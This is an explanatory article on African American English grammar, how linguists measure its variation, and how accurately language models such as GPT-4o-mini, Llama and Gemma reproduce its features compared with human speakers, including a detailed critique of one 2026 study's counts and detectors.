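# Can language models use a dialect as its speakers do?

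## What is a dialect, and what does a speaker of one know?

A dialect, or variety, is a form of a language that the people of a region or social group share, with its own regular grammar, words and pronunciation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write text that looks like African American English (AAE), Bavarian or Indian English, but they may not use those dialects as native speakers do. In AAE, "he be working" normally means that he usually works or is usually at work, so it clashes with "right now" in the sentence "He ain't coming, he be working right now." A speaker would more likely say "he working right now". Someone who knows the dialect only from films might well accept the first sentence because it has two of the best-known marks of AAE, "ain't" and an unchanging "be".

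Linguists have studied African American English (AAE) closely since the 1960s, and much of the research on dialect in language models is about it. It is also called African American Vernacular English (AAVE), African American Language and Ebonics. Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, define it as a grammatically patterned variety used by many but not all African Americans, and by some other people. They cite estimates that 80 to 90 percent of Black Americans speak it. The linguist Lisa Green, in the survey chapter *African American English* for APiCS, an online atlas of language structures, ties it more narrowly to the working class. She adds that some people speak it natively, while others use it as a second variety or only in close networks. The two accounts are consistent if the estimates count everyone who uses some of the dialect some of the time.

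### Rules, and the rank of the standard

Speakers follow the rules of their dialect, mostly without knowing that the rules exist. Many AAE speakers leave off the last consonant of "test" and "hand" but pronounce the final "t" of "pant". John Rickford explains in *Suite for Ebony and Phonics* that speakers can drop the second of two final consonants only if the vocal cords vibrate for both, as in "nd", or for neither, as in "st". In "nt" they vibrate only for the "n", so the "t" stays. Critics have long put the dropped consonants down to laziness, but a speaker who was merely saving effort would drop the "t" of "pant" too.

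The standard variety, which schools teach and people expect in formal writing, is one dialect among others, and it owes its status to social history. In *The Logic of Nonstandard English*, William Labov (1969) argued against the common belief among schoolteachers that nonstandard speech is illogical. He attributed its differences from the standard to social conventions whose prestige keeps shifting. For example, speakers in southern England once pronounced a hard "g" at the end of "sing", as some northerners still do, but later dropped it. Geoffrey Pullum, in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, points out that nobody called Queen Elizabeth II sloppy for leaving out this "g", while speakers of African American English are called sloppy for leaving out the final "t" in "test".

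Pullum was writing about a public dispute that began in December 1996, when the school board of Oakland, California, recognised AAE, under the name Ebonics, as the primary language of its African American students. Newspapers around the world ridiculed the decision as an endorsement of slang. Slang is a small set of mostly short-lived words with no grammar of its own. In January 1997 the Linguistic Society of America voted unanimously for a resolution that described the dialect as systematic and rule-governed.

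One of the mocking columns uses features of AAE without following its rules. In it, William Raspberry, an African American columnist at the Washington Post, made up a conversation with a cab driver that contains thirty-two words of AAE. Pullum found four mistakes with "be" in it. The driver asks "What you be talkin' 'bout, my man?" and explains "I be sayin' hello". Both sentences are about what is going on at that moment, so a speaker would say "What you talkin' 'bout" and "I'm sayin' hello". Being African American had not taught Raspberry the dialect, which people have to learn like any other.

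### Four features of AAE

Habitual "be" marks something that recurs. In Green's textbook chapter *Syntax part 1* (2002), "Bruce running" means that Bruce is running now or these days, and "Bruce be running" means that he usually runs or is usually running. The recurrence can also lie in the subject. "Some iMacs be tangerine" means that tangerine iMacs keep turning up, not that individual computers change colour. For the same reason, a speaker can say "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" but, according to APiCS, not "A baptismal pool be behind the choir stands", since a single pool stays in one place and nothing recurs. Unlike "is", habitual "be" does not change to "am" or "are", its negative is "don't be", and it cannot begin a question. Speakers ask "Do Sue be singing?", whereas Labov (1998), in *Coexistent systems in African-American English*, gives "Be he doing that?" as impossible.

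The rule about repetition has exceptions, though. A man in West Philadelphia called to a woman from a truck, "Hey baby, this be Heywood!" A twelve-year-old in Chicago, dividing the blame for a single incident, said "it be half on me and half on her". Labov, who cites both, thinks that such sentences almost always describe a lasting state, usually with some intensity. So one "be" without a habitual meaning does not show that a text is inauthentic. Raspberry's uses are mistakes because they are plain remarks about the present moment, and nothing in them calls for "be".

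The null copula is a missing "is" or "are". AAE speakers can say "she a teacher" for "she is a teacher", where "is" is the copula, the form of "be" that links a subject to a description. They can also omit the helping verb in "she is running". In *Contraction, Deletion, and Inherent Variability of the English Copula* (1969), Labov worked mainly from recordings of boys and teenagers in Harlem talking among themselves. Labov argued that asking them which sentences sounded right would not have worked, because speakers' judgements about a low-prestige dialect tend to reflect the standard dialect.

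The recordings showed a close match between the two varieties. AAE speakers can leave out "is" or "are" wherever standard speakers can shorten it, and nowhere else. Standard speakers don't shorten the end of "He's as nice as he says he is" to "he says he's", and AAE speakers don't end that sentence with "he says he". "He's unfortunately here" is grammatical in standard English and "He unfortunately here" is grammatical in AAE, but both are ungrammatical without "here". The match covers only "is" and "are". AAE speakers kept the verb in "I'm" in well over 99 percent of Labov's cases, and they keep "was" and "were", so "Bruce running" cannot mean that Bruce was running.

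Children learn this early. Green (2004), in *Syntactic and Semantic Patterns in Child African American English*, recorded a four-year-old in Louisiana who said of another child, "Yes, she a baby", and, when the other child objected, "Yes she is." The four-year-old left out "is" where it is optional and used it at the end of the sentence, where it is required.

Negative concord means marking a single negation on several words, so "I don't never have no problems" means "I don't ever have any problems". That sentence has three negative words, so it would still be negative even if two negatives made a positive. Pullum compares Italian, where "nobody telephoned" is "Non ha telefonato nessuno", with two negative words. The construction carries no stigma in Italian, and popes and serious newspapers use it. AAE speakers can also put the negative verb first in a statement, as in "Ain't nobody gonna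 find out". The subject must then be indefinite, like "nobody", so "Ain't the teacher gonna find out" is not a possible statement.

Perfective "done" presents an event as finished, with a result that still holds. "Bruce done left" means that he has already left. "Done" comes only before verbs, whereas "be" can also come before adjectives, nouns and places. Labov further restricts "done" to verbs that do not describe states. In a very large collection of everyday speech that the linguist Elizabeth Dayton made in Philadelphia, adverbs that count occasions occur with "done" ("I done got wet twice") and adverbs of habit, such as "always", occur with "be", almost without exception. "Done" can also express indignation, as in a complaint about a cheating husband who was "talking 'bout he done went to work".

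The grammatical limits on "done" are less firm. J. Michael Terry's *Variation in the Interpretation and Use of the African American English Preverbal Done Construction* (2010) reports that the same speaker in a North Carolina community might accept "John done baked a cake yesterday" one day and reject it the next.

Outsiders often cannot tell that they have missed something. Rickford presented the sentence "She BIN married", with stress on "BIN", to 25 African Americans and 25 white Americans and asked whether the woman was still married. The stressed "BIN" means that she is, and has been for a long time. Twenty-three of the African Americans answered correctly, compared with eight of the white Americans. The sentence has no unfamiliar words, and its grammar looks like ordinary English with a "has" left out.

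This is largely why Green distrusts the lists of features that people often use to define AAE. Green argues that a list does not show how the dialect works as a system or what its speakers know. White Southerners also say "done", and some Irish speakers of English have their own "be", but they do not necessarily use these words as AAE speakers do. Linguists disagree about how unified the system is. Labov divides AAE into a nearly complete general English grammar and a smaller set of additions, mainly particles such as "be" and "done", while Green treats it as one whole. On either account, simply adding the particles to standard sentences would not produce the dialect, because the particles have their own rules.

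### Accent, words, grammar and manner

A dialect includes vocabulary and grammar as well as pronunciation, while an accent is only pronunciation, so a person can speak standard grammar in any accent. The difference matters for language models because so much of their output is writing, which shows accent only through spellings such as "dere" for "there". Writing also loses the stress that distinguishes "BIN married" from "been married", unless the writer adds capitals. Respelling words is an easy way to make a text look like dialect, even though its grammar may still be standard.

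A dialect's vocabulary spreads more easily than some of its grammar. Slang such as "whassup" spread so far beyond African American communities that, as Rickford notes, many people do not know where it began, whereas some of the distinctive verb forms are rare or missing in the speech of white Americans. Speakers also share conversational habits, such as how they greet, tease, tell a story or show disapproval, and these overlap with grammar. In "He call hisself cooking", an example in APiCS, the speaker means that the man's cooking does not amount to much. Someone who used the sentence as a neutral report that he was cooking would be using it grammatically but in the wrong situation.

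### How speakers vary

Rickford doubts that anybody uses every AAE feature all the time, and all the Harlem speakers Labov studied sometimes kept an "is" or "are" that they could have dropped. Usage also varies with place, class, age and setting. In southwest Louisiana, AAE may share patterns with Louisiana Creole that speakers elsewhere do not have. The distinctive verb forms are more common among working-class speakers than middle-class ones, among adolescents than middle-aged people, and in street conversations than in sermons.

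Even habitual "be" has changed over time. Labov, relying on work by Guy Bailey, holds that "be" with an "-ing" verb became a marker of habit only among speakers born after 1944, mostly in cities. Rickford has argued that older rural speakers already show signs of the habitual meaning and that the change was mainly in frequency. Either way, frequent use of forms like "he be working" would suit a young speaker from a city better than a farmer born in 1900.

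A speaker also moves between more and less dialectal speech according to listener, topic and setting, which linguists call style-shifting. *You Know My Steez*, a study of such shifts, reports an example from 1994 research by Rickford and McNair-Knox. A speaker they called Foxy Boston left out the copula 70 percent of the time (197 of 283 chances) with a Black interviewer she knew, and 40 percent of the time (70 of 176) with a white interviewer she did not know. Because the interviewers differed in both race and familiarity, these figures cannot separate the two effects. They do show that one speaker's rate can vary, which matters when researchers use a rate to test a model's accuracy.

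AAE speakers know when not to use the dialect, and many are also comfortable in standard English. Pullum describes two African Americans chatting in AAE behind a shop counter. When a white customer comes in with a question, the answer may have dramatically different grammar from the sentence before it. Habit and courtesy may explain some of this, but people also have reasons to be careful. Employers and schools have discriminated against AAE speakers because of how they speak or write, and Sandoval and colleagues give this as a reason why Black Americans hesitate to use the dialect outside personal settings.

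### How a language model learns to write

A language model learns English differently from a person. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text, and at each point it predicts the next word or piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Nobody supplies a rule for "be", so whatever the model learns about the word comes from examples. Later stages, called post-training, turn the predictor into an assistant. In one, fine-tuning, training continues on sample requests paired with good answers. In another, people or other models compare answers to the same request. A separate reward model learns from these preferences to score answers, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

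In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) cite earlier research that found models tend to reply in the standard when users write in a dialect. Each stage of training probably contributes. AAE is mainly spoken, so written text under-represents it. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer in the standard if nearly all the sample answers are written that way, and the people who compare answers may take standard grammar for a sign of quality. Some of the AAE in training text also comes from people who don't speak it. Sandoval and colleagues point to research on social media posts in which non-Black Americans mimic or mock the dialect. A model trained to predict text learns from those posts too, and from columns like Raspberry's.

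## What would count as using a dialect accurately?

The easiest test of accuracy is whether a text contains any features of the dialect, and Raspberry's invented cab driver would pass it. Counting features will catch a model that replies in standard English when asked for AAE. But it won't distinguish Raspberry from a native speaker, and it gives the highest score to a caricature with an "ain't" in every sentence.

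A stricter test is whether the sentences are grammatical in the dialect. Raspberry fails this test because of the driver's uses of "be". But a text with no dialect in it would pass, since many everyday standard sentences, such as "She left yesterday", are also grammatical in AAE. A text that uses every optional feature at every opportunity would pass too, though Rickford doubts that anybody talks like that. The judges are also not always consistent, as Terry found with "done".

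The next test compares how often the writer and the dialect's speakers use a feature. If speakers leave out "is" in half the places where they could, an accurate writer should do so about half the time. This test detects overuse as well as underuse, but it requires a fair amount of text, since a rate can't be measured from a single sentence. The tester must also choose which speakers and which setting to match, because even one speaker's rate can vary. Foxy Boston's rate depended on who was interviewing her, and both of her rates are authentic.

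A writer can also use a feature at the right rate but in the wrong places. Speakers of AAE leave out "is" more often in "she gonna leave" than in "she a nurse", although both are grammatical. The word after "is" affects how likely speakers are to leave it out, and linguists call a factor like this a constraint. Matching the constraints is harder than matching the rate, because hardly anyone is aware of them.

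Accurate use of a dialect also has to suit the occasion. The two people chatting behind Pullum's shop counter would sound odd if they answered the white customer exactly as they talk to each other, however good their grammar. "He call hisself cooking" is wrong as a neutral report. Researchers can measure part of this by comparing how often dialect features appear with different listeners and topics, but they can't tell from counts whether a tease suits the conversation.

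The last test is whether speakers accept the text as something that they, or people they know, would say. Speakers can notice problems that no list of features covers, such as a dated word or a stereotyped life story, and researchers have used this test on text written by models. But as Labov saw, speakers' judgements lean towards the standard dialect. Speakers may also accept a text because of a few familiar expressions and overlook that a feature appears too often or too rarely. So a text that passes this test may still fail the easier ones.

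### Counting the places where a feature could occur

Linguists measure rates and constraints with variation analysis, which starts by deciding which places count. In *Rappin on the copula coffin*, Rickford, Ball and colleagues (1991) applied it to the missing copula in recordings of about thirty AAE speakers from East Palo Alto, a low-income and mostly African American community in California. In a story about a quarrel at school, a fourteen-year-old called Tinky said "We trippin'", which counts because she could have said "we're". Her "I am serious" does not count, because speakers almost never drop "am". Neither does "Tanya stupid", because in fast speech a listener can't tell whether there was an "s" before "stupid". The researchers set aside about 2,000 present-tense forms for reasons like these and kept 1,424.

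Counting features per sentence, as Dunlap and McCoy do for language models, avoids this work, but the result then depends partly on how many places in a text allow each feature. Speakers keep "was" and "were", so a past-tense story has few places where they would drop the copula, and even a perfect imitation would get a low count.

The researchers then sort the places into full forms ("she is"), shortened forms ("she's") and missing verbs, and choose a formula for the rate of missing verbs. In East Palo Alto, the verb was missing in 53 percent of all the places. Labov's formula gives 67 percent for the same recordings because it leaves the full forms out of the total, on the theory that speakers first shorten "is" and then delete what remains. Someone who compared a model's rate under one formula with a published human rate under the other could find a gap of 14 points where there was none.

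For each place, the researchers also note the circumstances, such as the subject, the next word and the speaker's age. A computer program then estimates how much each of them matters, using the equation

logit(p) = b0 + b1 + b2 + …

Here p is the probability that the verb is missing, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). b0 is a baseline, and each further b is the effect of one circumstance, positive if it makes a missing verb more likely. The effects are added on the log-odds scale because adding them to p could produce a probability above 1. Because the program estimates all the effects together, it can separate the influence of the next word from that of, say, the subject.

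Older studies report each effect as a weight w between 0 and 1, which converts to log odds as ln(w/(1 − w)), so .5 means no effect. In East Palo Alto, the baseline was .35 (−0.62). The weights were .82 (+1.52) for the youngest age group, .36 (−0.58) for "is" as opposed to "are", and .62 (+0.49) for a pronoun as subject. With the baseline, these add up to 0.81. A following noun phrase, as in "she a nurse", had a weight of .27 (−0.99), which lowers the sum to −0.18 and gives a 45 percent probability of omitting the verb. With "gonna" (.83, or +1.59) instead of a noun phrase, the sum is 2.40 and the probability is 92 percent.

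The last two columns of the table repeat this calculation for the youngest and oldest speakers, always with "is" and a pronoun subject. The Detroit columns are plain percentages from a 1969 survey by the linguist Walt Wolfram. Rickford and colleagues reprint these percentages with a misprint corrected.

| What follows | Detroit, working class | Detroit, middle class | East Palo Alto, weight | Youngest, calculated | Oldest, calculated |
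|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gonna" | 79% | 33% | .83 | 92% | 42% |
| verb in "-ing" | 50% | 11% | .67 | 82% | 23% |
| place ("out there") | 44% | 13% | .47 | 67% | 12% |
| adjective | 47% | 4% | .45 | 65% | 11% |
| noun phrase | 37% | 2% | .27 | 45% | 5% |

The levels differ greatly between groups, but the order is nearly the same in each column. Rickford and colleagues compared ten earlier sets of figures from New York, Detroit, Texas and California and found much the same order. Only seven of the forty pairs of neighbouring categories in those sets were reversed. Four of the seven reversals were between places and adjectives, whose order is the least stable part of the pattern.

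Speakers do not necessarily know every pattern found in recordings of their speech. Bender (2004), in *On the Boundaries of Linguistic Competence*, tested for such knowledge with an experiment at a Californian community college. Thirty-five listeners heard women say sentences such as "She my piano teacher" and "She teachin me piano", with and without "is", and rated how educated, likeable or reliable each woman sounded. Bender reasoned that if a missing "is" lowers a woman's rating, it should lower it more before a noun, where speakers omit "is" less often. Likewise, including "is" should raise the rating most before a verb.

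Both predictions held for the four African American listeners who knew AAE but said they didn't speak it. For the eleven who spoke it, only the prediction about the spoken "is" held, and when "is" was missing, the difference was the reverse of the one predicted. The other twenty listeners showed neither effect. As Bender acknowledges, this is weak support from a small group and one set of sentences, but it suggests that people learn the constraint when they grow up around the dialect. The AAE speakers also rated the women as less educated, and as having worse jobs, when "is" was missing. The setting was a college and the experimenter was white, which may have encouraged them to judge by standard English. Anyone who asks speakers to rate dialect text faces the same problem.

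### The same rate in different places

The overall rate isn't enough. Suppose a speaker and an imitator each produce 100 sentences in which "is" or "are" could be left out, with the same mix of following words.

| What follows | Chances | Missing, speaker | Missing, imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gonna" | 10 | 9 (90%) | 5 (50%) |
| verb in "-ing" | 30 | 21 (70%) | 16 (53%) |
| adjective | 30 | 15 (50%) | 16 (53%) |
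| noun phrase | 30 | 9 (30%) | 17 (57%) |
| All | 100 | 54 (54%) | 54 (54%) |

The imitator leaves out the verb about half the time, as AAE speakers do, but does so regardless of what comes next. The speaker's odds of leaving it out are 21 to 9 before a verb in "-ing" and 9 to 21 before a noun phrase, an odds ratio of about 5.4. The East Palo Alto weights imply almost the same ratio. The imitator's ratio is about 0.9. All the sentences are grammatical and the total number of omissions is the same, so the difference appears only when omissions are counted separately by what follows.

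The overall rate can also mislead in the other direction. If the same speaker told a story with 60 verbs in "-ing", 10 cases of "gonna", 20 adjectives and 10 noun phrases, the overall rate would rise to 64 percent even though the speaker's habits had not changed. A researcher who compared the story with the first set of sentences might conclude that the speaker had begun to use the dialect more.

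Even a hundred sentences is a fairly small sample. The gap before noun phrases is nine missing verbs against seventeen, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty. "Gonna" has only ten cases. Sample size is less of a problem with models, which can write as much as a researcher wants. For human speakers, researchers are limited to the recordings they have, and features such as "done" are much rarer than the copula.

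### What human imitators get right

People who imitate a dialect are a useful comparison because linguists have tested some of them in this way. Mary Bucholtz and Qiuana Lopez studied a crude form of imitation, white characters in Hollywood films who put on AAE, and found that these performances use very few of the dialect's features and often break its rules.

The white Australian rapper Iggy Azalea, who moved to Miami at sixteen, is a much better imitator. *'First things first, I'm the realest'* (Eberhardt and Freeman, 2015) analysed 48 of her songs and found that she left out the copula in 226 of 304 possible places, or 74.3 percent. Among the African American rappers in the comparison, Juvenile left it out 75 percent of the time and Trina 72.5 percent. Eminem, a white rapper who grew up in a largely African American neighbourhood near Detroit, hardly ever left out "is" in his lyrics and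 left out "are" about 15 percent of the time.

Azalea's missing verbs are also in the right places. The rate was 90 percent before "gonna", 89 before verbs in "-ing", 75 before both adjectives and places, and 48 before noun phrases. Going by the published weights, the odds before an "-ing" verb were about seven times those before a noun phrase, compared with five and a half times in East Palo Alto. The songs also contain features that imitators seldom attempt, such as stressed "BEEN" and "done", and they use habitual "be" correctly. An imitator can therefore pass the tests of grammar, rate and constraints, at least in songs, which are rehearsed and which other people may have helped to write. (The rapper T.I., her mentor, said that she writes her own.)

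Eberhardt and Freeman call this a hyper-performance. In their figures, Juvenile left out "is" more often than Azalea did and Trina left out "are" more often, although they say she exceeds the other artists in every category. She differs more clearly from them in leaving out the copula almost only when performing. In five radio interviews she had 180 chances to leave it out and did so once, while jokingly imitating another rapper. The African American rappers left it out in interviews too, though less often than in their songs.

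Their main objection is that Azalea profits from African American language without facing the discrimination its speakers face, which they argue makes even an accurate performance a kind of blackface. One lyric, "I'm faster than a runaway slave master", caused an outcry. The line is grammatical, so measuring its linguistic features would reveal no error, but probably few speakers would accept it as their own.

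Guy and Cutler (2011), in *Speech style and authenticity*, looked for signs of performance in the speech itself. They studied how often white hip-hop fans who shift towards AAE drop the "t" or "d" at the end of a word. English speakers drop it most in simple words such as "mist", less in irregular past forms such as "left", and least in regular ones such as "missed". Gregory Guy had earlier proposed that if a speaker keeps the consonant in a share x of regular past forms, the share should be x² for irregular ones and x³ for simple words. His explanation is that the mind builds words in stages, and the consonant can drop at three stages in a simple word but at only one in a regular past form.

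On this theory, style works on the finished word and affects all three kinds equally. A hypothetical speaker might normally keep 80 percent of the final consonants in words like "missed" and so 51 percent in words like "mist" (0.8³). If this speaker puts on a more casual style and drops three in ten of the remaining consonants, the figures fall to 56 and 36 percent. But someone who normally kept 56 percent in "missed" would keep only 18 percent in "mist" (0.56³), so the mismatch reveals the performance. Guy and Cutler found this kind of distortion when they compared the hip-hop fans with AAE speakers, and concluded that some of the fans were performing.

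The test can wrongly suggest that a speaker is putting on a style. Holliday (2014), in *He Didn’(t) Give Up When Things Got Har(d)*, applied it to Barack and Michelle Obama's 2012 convention speeches and a joint television interview. They dropped the consonants at almost the same overall rate, 31.4 and 31.7 percent. Barack Obama kept 66 percent in simple words, where the cube rule predicts 55. Michelle Obama kept 69 percent, where the rule predicts only 23, so she appears to be the one putting on a style. But Holliday points out that the AAE speakers in Wolfram's Detroit survey also showed a smaller difference between the kinds of word, so her speech may instead be closer to AAE than her husband's. With only 46 regular past forms from her, it is hard to choose between these two explanations.

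The linguist Sonya Fix has studied white women who belong to African American communities and speak AAE much like native speakers. They tend to avoid the dialect's most stereotyped features, while performers in the media rely on them. Cecelia Cutler found a similar pattern among white hip-hop fans. Those on the edge of the scene used such features more boldly than those at its centre. These findings complicate the idea that using more dialect features makes a text more authentic.

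Linguists have disagreed about individual cases since at least 1980. That year Labov discussed Carla, a white girl described in Eileen Hatala's 1976 thesis, and doubted that she had acquired the grammar of African American English (AAE). Eberhardt and Freeman cite Hatala's thesis as evidence that white people can use AAE as natives do. Jacobs-Huey (1997), in *Is there an authentic African American speech community*, reexamined the case. Sweetland (2002), in *Unexpected but authentic use of an ethnically-marked dialect*, argues that a young white person can count as a member of the group, depending on local ideas about race, class and who belongs to the place. Sweetland sees a tension between linguists' theories of authenticity and how speakers themselves decide who is authentic.

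### Whose speech should be the target?

This disagreement matters for measuring models, because every rate and constraint depends on which speakers researchers chose to study. Traditionally, the choice was strict. Labov, in *The linguistic consequences of being a lame*, found the most regular form of AAE among children and adolescents in street peer groups. The core members of a group left out "is" most consistently. More isolated young people, whom the groups called "lames", followed the same rules less regularly and showed the influence of other dialects. A strict choice gives researchers a clear standard for judging a model's output. If anything anyone says counts as authentic, no output can be wrong, and a researcher couldn't object even to Raspberry's cab driver.

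Mary Bucholtz, Penelope Eckert and Nikolas Coupland questioned this way of working in essays published in 2003, arguing that the "authentic speaker" is partly an invention of researchers. Linguists looked for people with deep local roots who spoke without self-consciousness, set aside those who didn't fit, and treated the speech of the rest as the real dialect. The isolated young people in Labov's study are African Americans who grew up in the same neighbourhoods, and it isn't obvious why their speech should count for less. Foxy Boston was adapting to a listener in both interviews, so we can't simply treat relaxed speech as natural and careful speech as a performance. Bucholtz would rather study how people establish that they, or others, are genuine, which is close to what Sweetland describes.

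Their criticism also applies to averages taken from a corpus, a collection of recorded or written language. In *African American Vernacular English in California*, Rickford (2015) recalls two women whom the anthropologist Claudia Mitchell-Kernan studied around 1970. Rita was poor and dealt almost entirely with people in her own community, while Esther earned more and also knew many professionals outside it. Their usage differed accordingly, so an average of the two would describe neither woman. The 53 percent figure for East Palo Alto has the same problem, because the calculated rate before a noun phrase is 45 percent for the youngest speakers and 5 percent for the oldest.

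The target can be a distribution over speakers instead of an average, so individual texts could differ widely and still be accurate. Suppose that half the speakers in a community leave out the copula 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent. A model that always left it out 50 percent of the time would match the average but no individual speaker. The equation can account for this by adding a personal offset for each speaker, which is large for Rita and small for Esther. A researcher could then ask a model for many texts, each in the voice of a person of a given age, place and background, and check whether the offsets spread out as they do among real people.

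The constraints strengthen this reply because they vary less than the rates do. Middle-class speakers in Detroit omitted the copula far less often than working-class speakers, but both groups omitted it most often before "gonna" and least often before a noun phrase. A model that consistently reversed this order would be wrong by the standard of nearly every group that linguists have recorded, whichever group one considers most authentic.

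The distribution still depends on whom the researchers recorded. A corpus without people like Esther would make their speech look like a mistake, and one drawn only from interviews can't show how people talk when no interviewer is there. More varied recordings would reduce this problem, but they wouldn't settle whether Sweetland's white speaker belongs in the sample. That is a question about membership, and people in the community may answer it differently from linguists.

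## Do models use dialect grammar as often, and in the same places, as speakers do?

The most detailed comparison for AAE is Dunlap and McCoy's, published in February 2026. They counted seven grammatical features in a large body of human AAE and in text that three language models wrote to resemble it. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-2-27B, all released in 2024 and fairly small even then.

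The human text comes from two corpora. The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL) is a public collection of recorded and transcribed interviews with AAE speakers from cities such as Washington, Detroit and Atlanta. Dunlap and McCoy used 272 interviews, about 109,000 sentences, with speakers born between 1890 and 2005. They also took a random sample of about 110,000 tweets from TwitterAAE, a corpus of 1.1 million tweets, mostly from 2013. Its compilers used information such as location to infer which users were likely to write AAE, so some of the tweets may come from people who don't speak it.

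### Two different requests

For the interviews, Dunlap and McCoy prompted each model to play an African American man or woman from a particular city in a sociolinguistic interview and to tell a natural, conversational life story of 4,000 to 5,000 words. They matched the proportions of genders and cities in CORAAL and generated 1,000 interviews with each model. For the tweets, they prompted the model to play "a casual Twitter user" and write 250 tweets in African American Vernacular English on everyday topics such as music, sports and friends. They repeated this 750 times.

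Only the second prompt asks for AAE. The interview prompt mentions the speaker's race but not the dialect, although the paper's discussion of its limits states that the prompts explicitly asked for it. Many African Americans would speak mostly standard English to an interviewer, so a model that did the same would still be following the prompt. When a model writes differently in the two sets, the cause may be the genre or whether the prompt asked for AAE.

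The life stories are also much shorter than the prompt required. Llama's and Gemma's average about 4,000 characters, or roughly 750 words, while the CORAAL interviews average 24,000.

Four of the seven features are habitual "be", the null copula, negative concord and perfective "done". The others are "ain't", double comparatives ("more happier") and multiple modals ("might can go"). For each feature, Dunlap and McCoy wrote a program that applies grammatical rules to the output of spaCy, a standard tool that labels parts of speech and links verbs to their subjects. They then compared the share of sentences with the feature in human and model text, using the two-proportion test:

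z = (p1 − p2) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n1 + 1/n2))

Here p1 and p2 are the two shares, n1 and n2 are the numbers of sentences, and p is the share in both texts combined. If the true shares were equal, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in twenty. The program found habitual "be" in 324 of 109,234 human interview sentences and 29 of Gemma's 59,590, which gives a z of 10.7. The test makes results look more certain than they are because it treats every sentence as independent, although sentences from the same speaker or the same generated story tend to be alike. This hardly matters when z is 10.7. All 21 differences in the interviews were statistically significant.

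### Too much and too little

The table gives the number of sentences with each feature per 10,000.

| Feature | Interviews: human | GPT-4o-mini | Llama | Gemma | Tweets: human | GPT-4o-mini | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ain't" | 85 | 0.7 | 159 | 254 | 242 | 116 | 881 | 202 |
| negative concord | 515 | 23 | 231 | 188 | 250 | 205 | 267 | 72 |
| null copula | 355 | 633 | 291 | above 355 | 255 | 255 | 254 | 98 |
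| habitual "be" | 30 | 11 | 14 | 5 | 44 | 88 | 4 | 36 |
| perfective "done" | 11 | 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 14 | 3 | 66 | 13 |
| multiple modals | 26 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| double comparative | 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Dunlap and McCoy emphasise that the models underuse AAE features. The models use them less often than people do in 31 of the 42 comparisons, but 12 of those 31 concern multiple modals and double comparatives, which are also rare in most of the human text. For the other five features, the models are below the human rate in 19 comparisons, above it in 8 and within 1 percent of it in 3.

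A single model can also overuse some dialect features and underuse others. In its tweets, Llama uses "ain't" 3.6 times as often as the human writers and "done" almost five times as often, but habitual "be" only a tenth as often. Making Llama's tweets more dialectal overall would bring habitual "be" closer to the human rate but push "ain't" further from it. The errors vary by genre too. GPT-4o-mini uses habitual "be" less than half as often as humans in the interviews but twice as often in the tweets. Gemma's use of "ain't" shifts the other way, from three times the human rate in the interviews to slightly below it in the tweets.

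Some statements in the paper don't match its figures. According to the text, all three models use the null copula less often than humans do in tweets, but the figures for Llama and GPT-4o-mini nearly match the human rate. According to the introduction, Llama uses habitual "be" at 14 percent of the human rate, but the tables give 46 percent for interviews and 10 percent for tweets.

### The subjects that go with each feature

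Dunlap and McCoy checked whether the models use "ain't", habitual "be", "done" and the null copula in the same places as humans by looking at the grammatical subject. For each feature, they listed the ten subjects that humans most often combine with it and compared how often humans and models use the feature with those subjects.

In many cases, a model never used habitual "be" with a given subject. For example, speakers in the interviews used it at a higher rate with "everybody" than with any of the other nine subjects, but none of the models used it with "everybody" at all. Dunlap and McCoy conclude that models use the features less often than speakers do with most subjects, but that the subjects with which they use them most are roughly the same.

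Here too the figures are less one-sided than the text. The models' rate of null copula is above the human rate in nine of the sixteen cases where there is a figure for a model, although the text describes it as lower with almost every subject in the interviews. The text also singles out "it" as a subject with which models avoid "ain't", but the rate with "it" is 0.004 for humans, 0.022 for Llama and 0.032 for Gemma, perhaps because these models often use stock phrases such as "it ain't easy".

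This is a much weaker test than the variation analysis of the copula in East Palo Alto. It isn't limited to places where speakers could leave out the verb, and it doesn't account for the next word, so it can't show whether the models omit "is" more often before "gonna" than before a noun. Many of the rates are also tiny. Those for habitual "be" are mostly between 0.001 and 0.003, and because they are rounded to three decimal places, a rate printed as 0.001 could be anything from 0.0005 to 0.0015.

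### How good are the detectors?

Dunlap and McCoy checked the programs on small sets of hand-labelled CORAAL sentences (around 500) and report accuracies between 96 and 100 percent. Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a program detects a rare feature. Dunlap and McCoy found habitual "be" in about 0.3 percent of interview sentences, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 99.7 percent of the time, which is better than the 99 percent they report for the real one. A random set of 500 sentences would include only one or two with habitual "be".

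Precision and recall are more useful measures than accuracy. Precision is the share of a detector's hits that are real, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Suppose that 30 of 10,000 sentences contain habitual "be" and that a detector finds all 30 but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. About 100 of its 130 hits will be false, so its precision is 23 percent even though its accuracy is 99 percent.

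The actual detector flagged only 30 of every 10,000 interview sentences, so it can't have made more than 30 false hits per 10,000. But an accuracy of 99 percent implies 100 errors per 10,000 sentences, so at least 70 of them would be cases it missed. The true rate of habitual "be" would then be at least 70 per 10,000, more than double the reported rate. Since the 99 percent is rounded and comes from a small sample, this calculation is only a reason to suspect that the reported rate is too low.

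A hand count gives another reason to doubt Dunlap and McCoy's counts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), a linguist labeled 500 turns of conversation from CORAAL and found habitual "be" in 14 and negative concord in 12. Dunlap and McCoy's programs found negative concord 17 times as often as habitual "be" in the same corpus. De Timmerman and colleagues used only interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the speaker, which probably made the speech more dialectal, but this should have made both features more common. More likely, the programs miss a lot of habitual "be", count too much as negative concord, or both. For example, "No, I never did" has two negative words but isn't negative concord, and people often answer questions this way.

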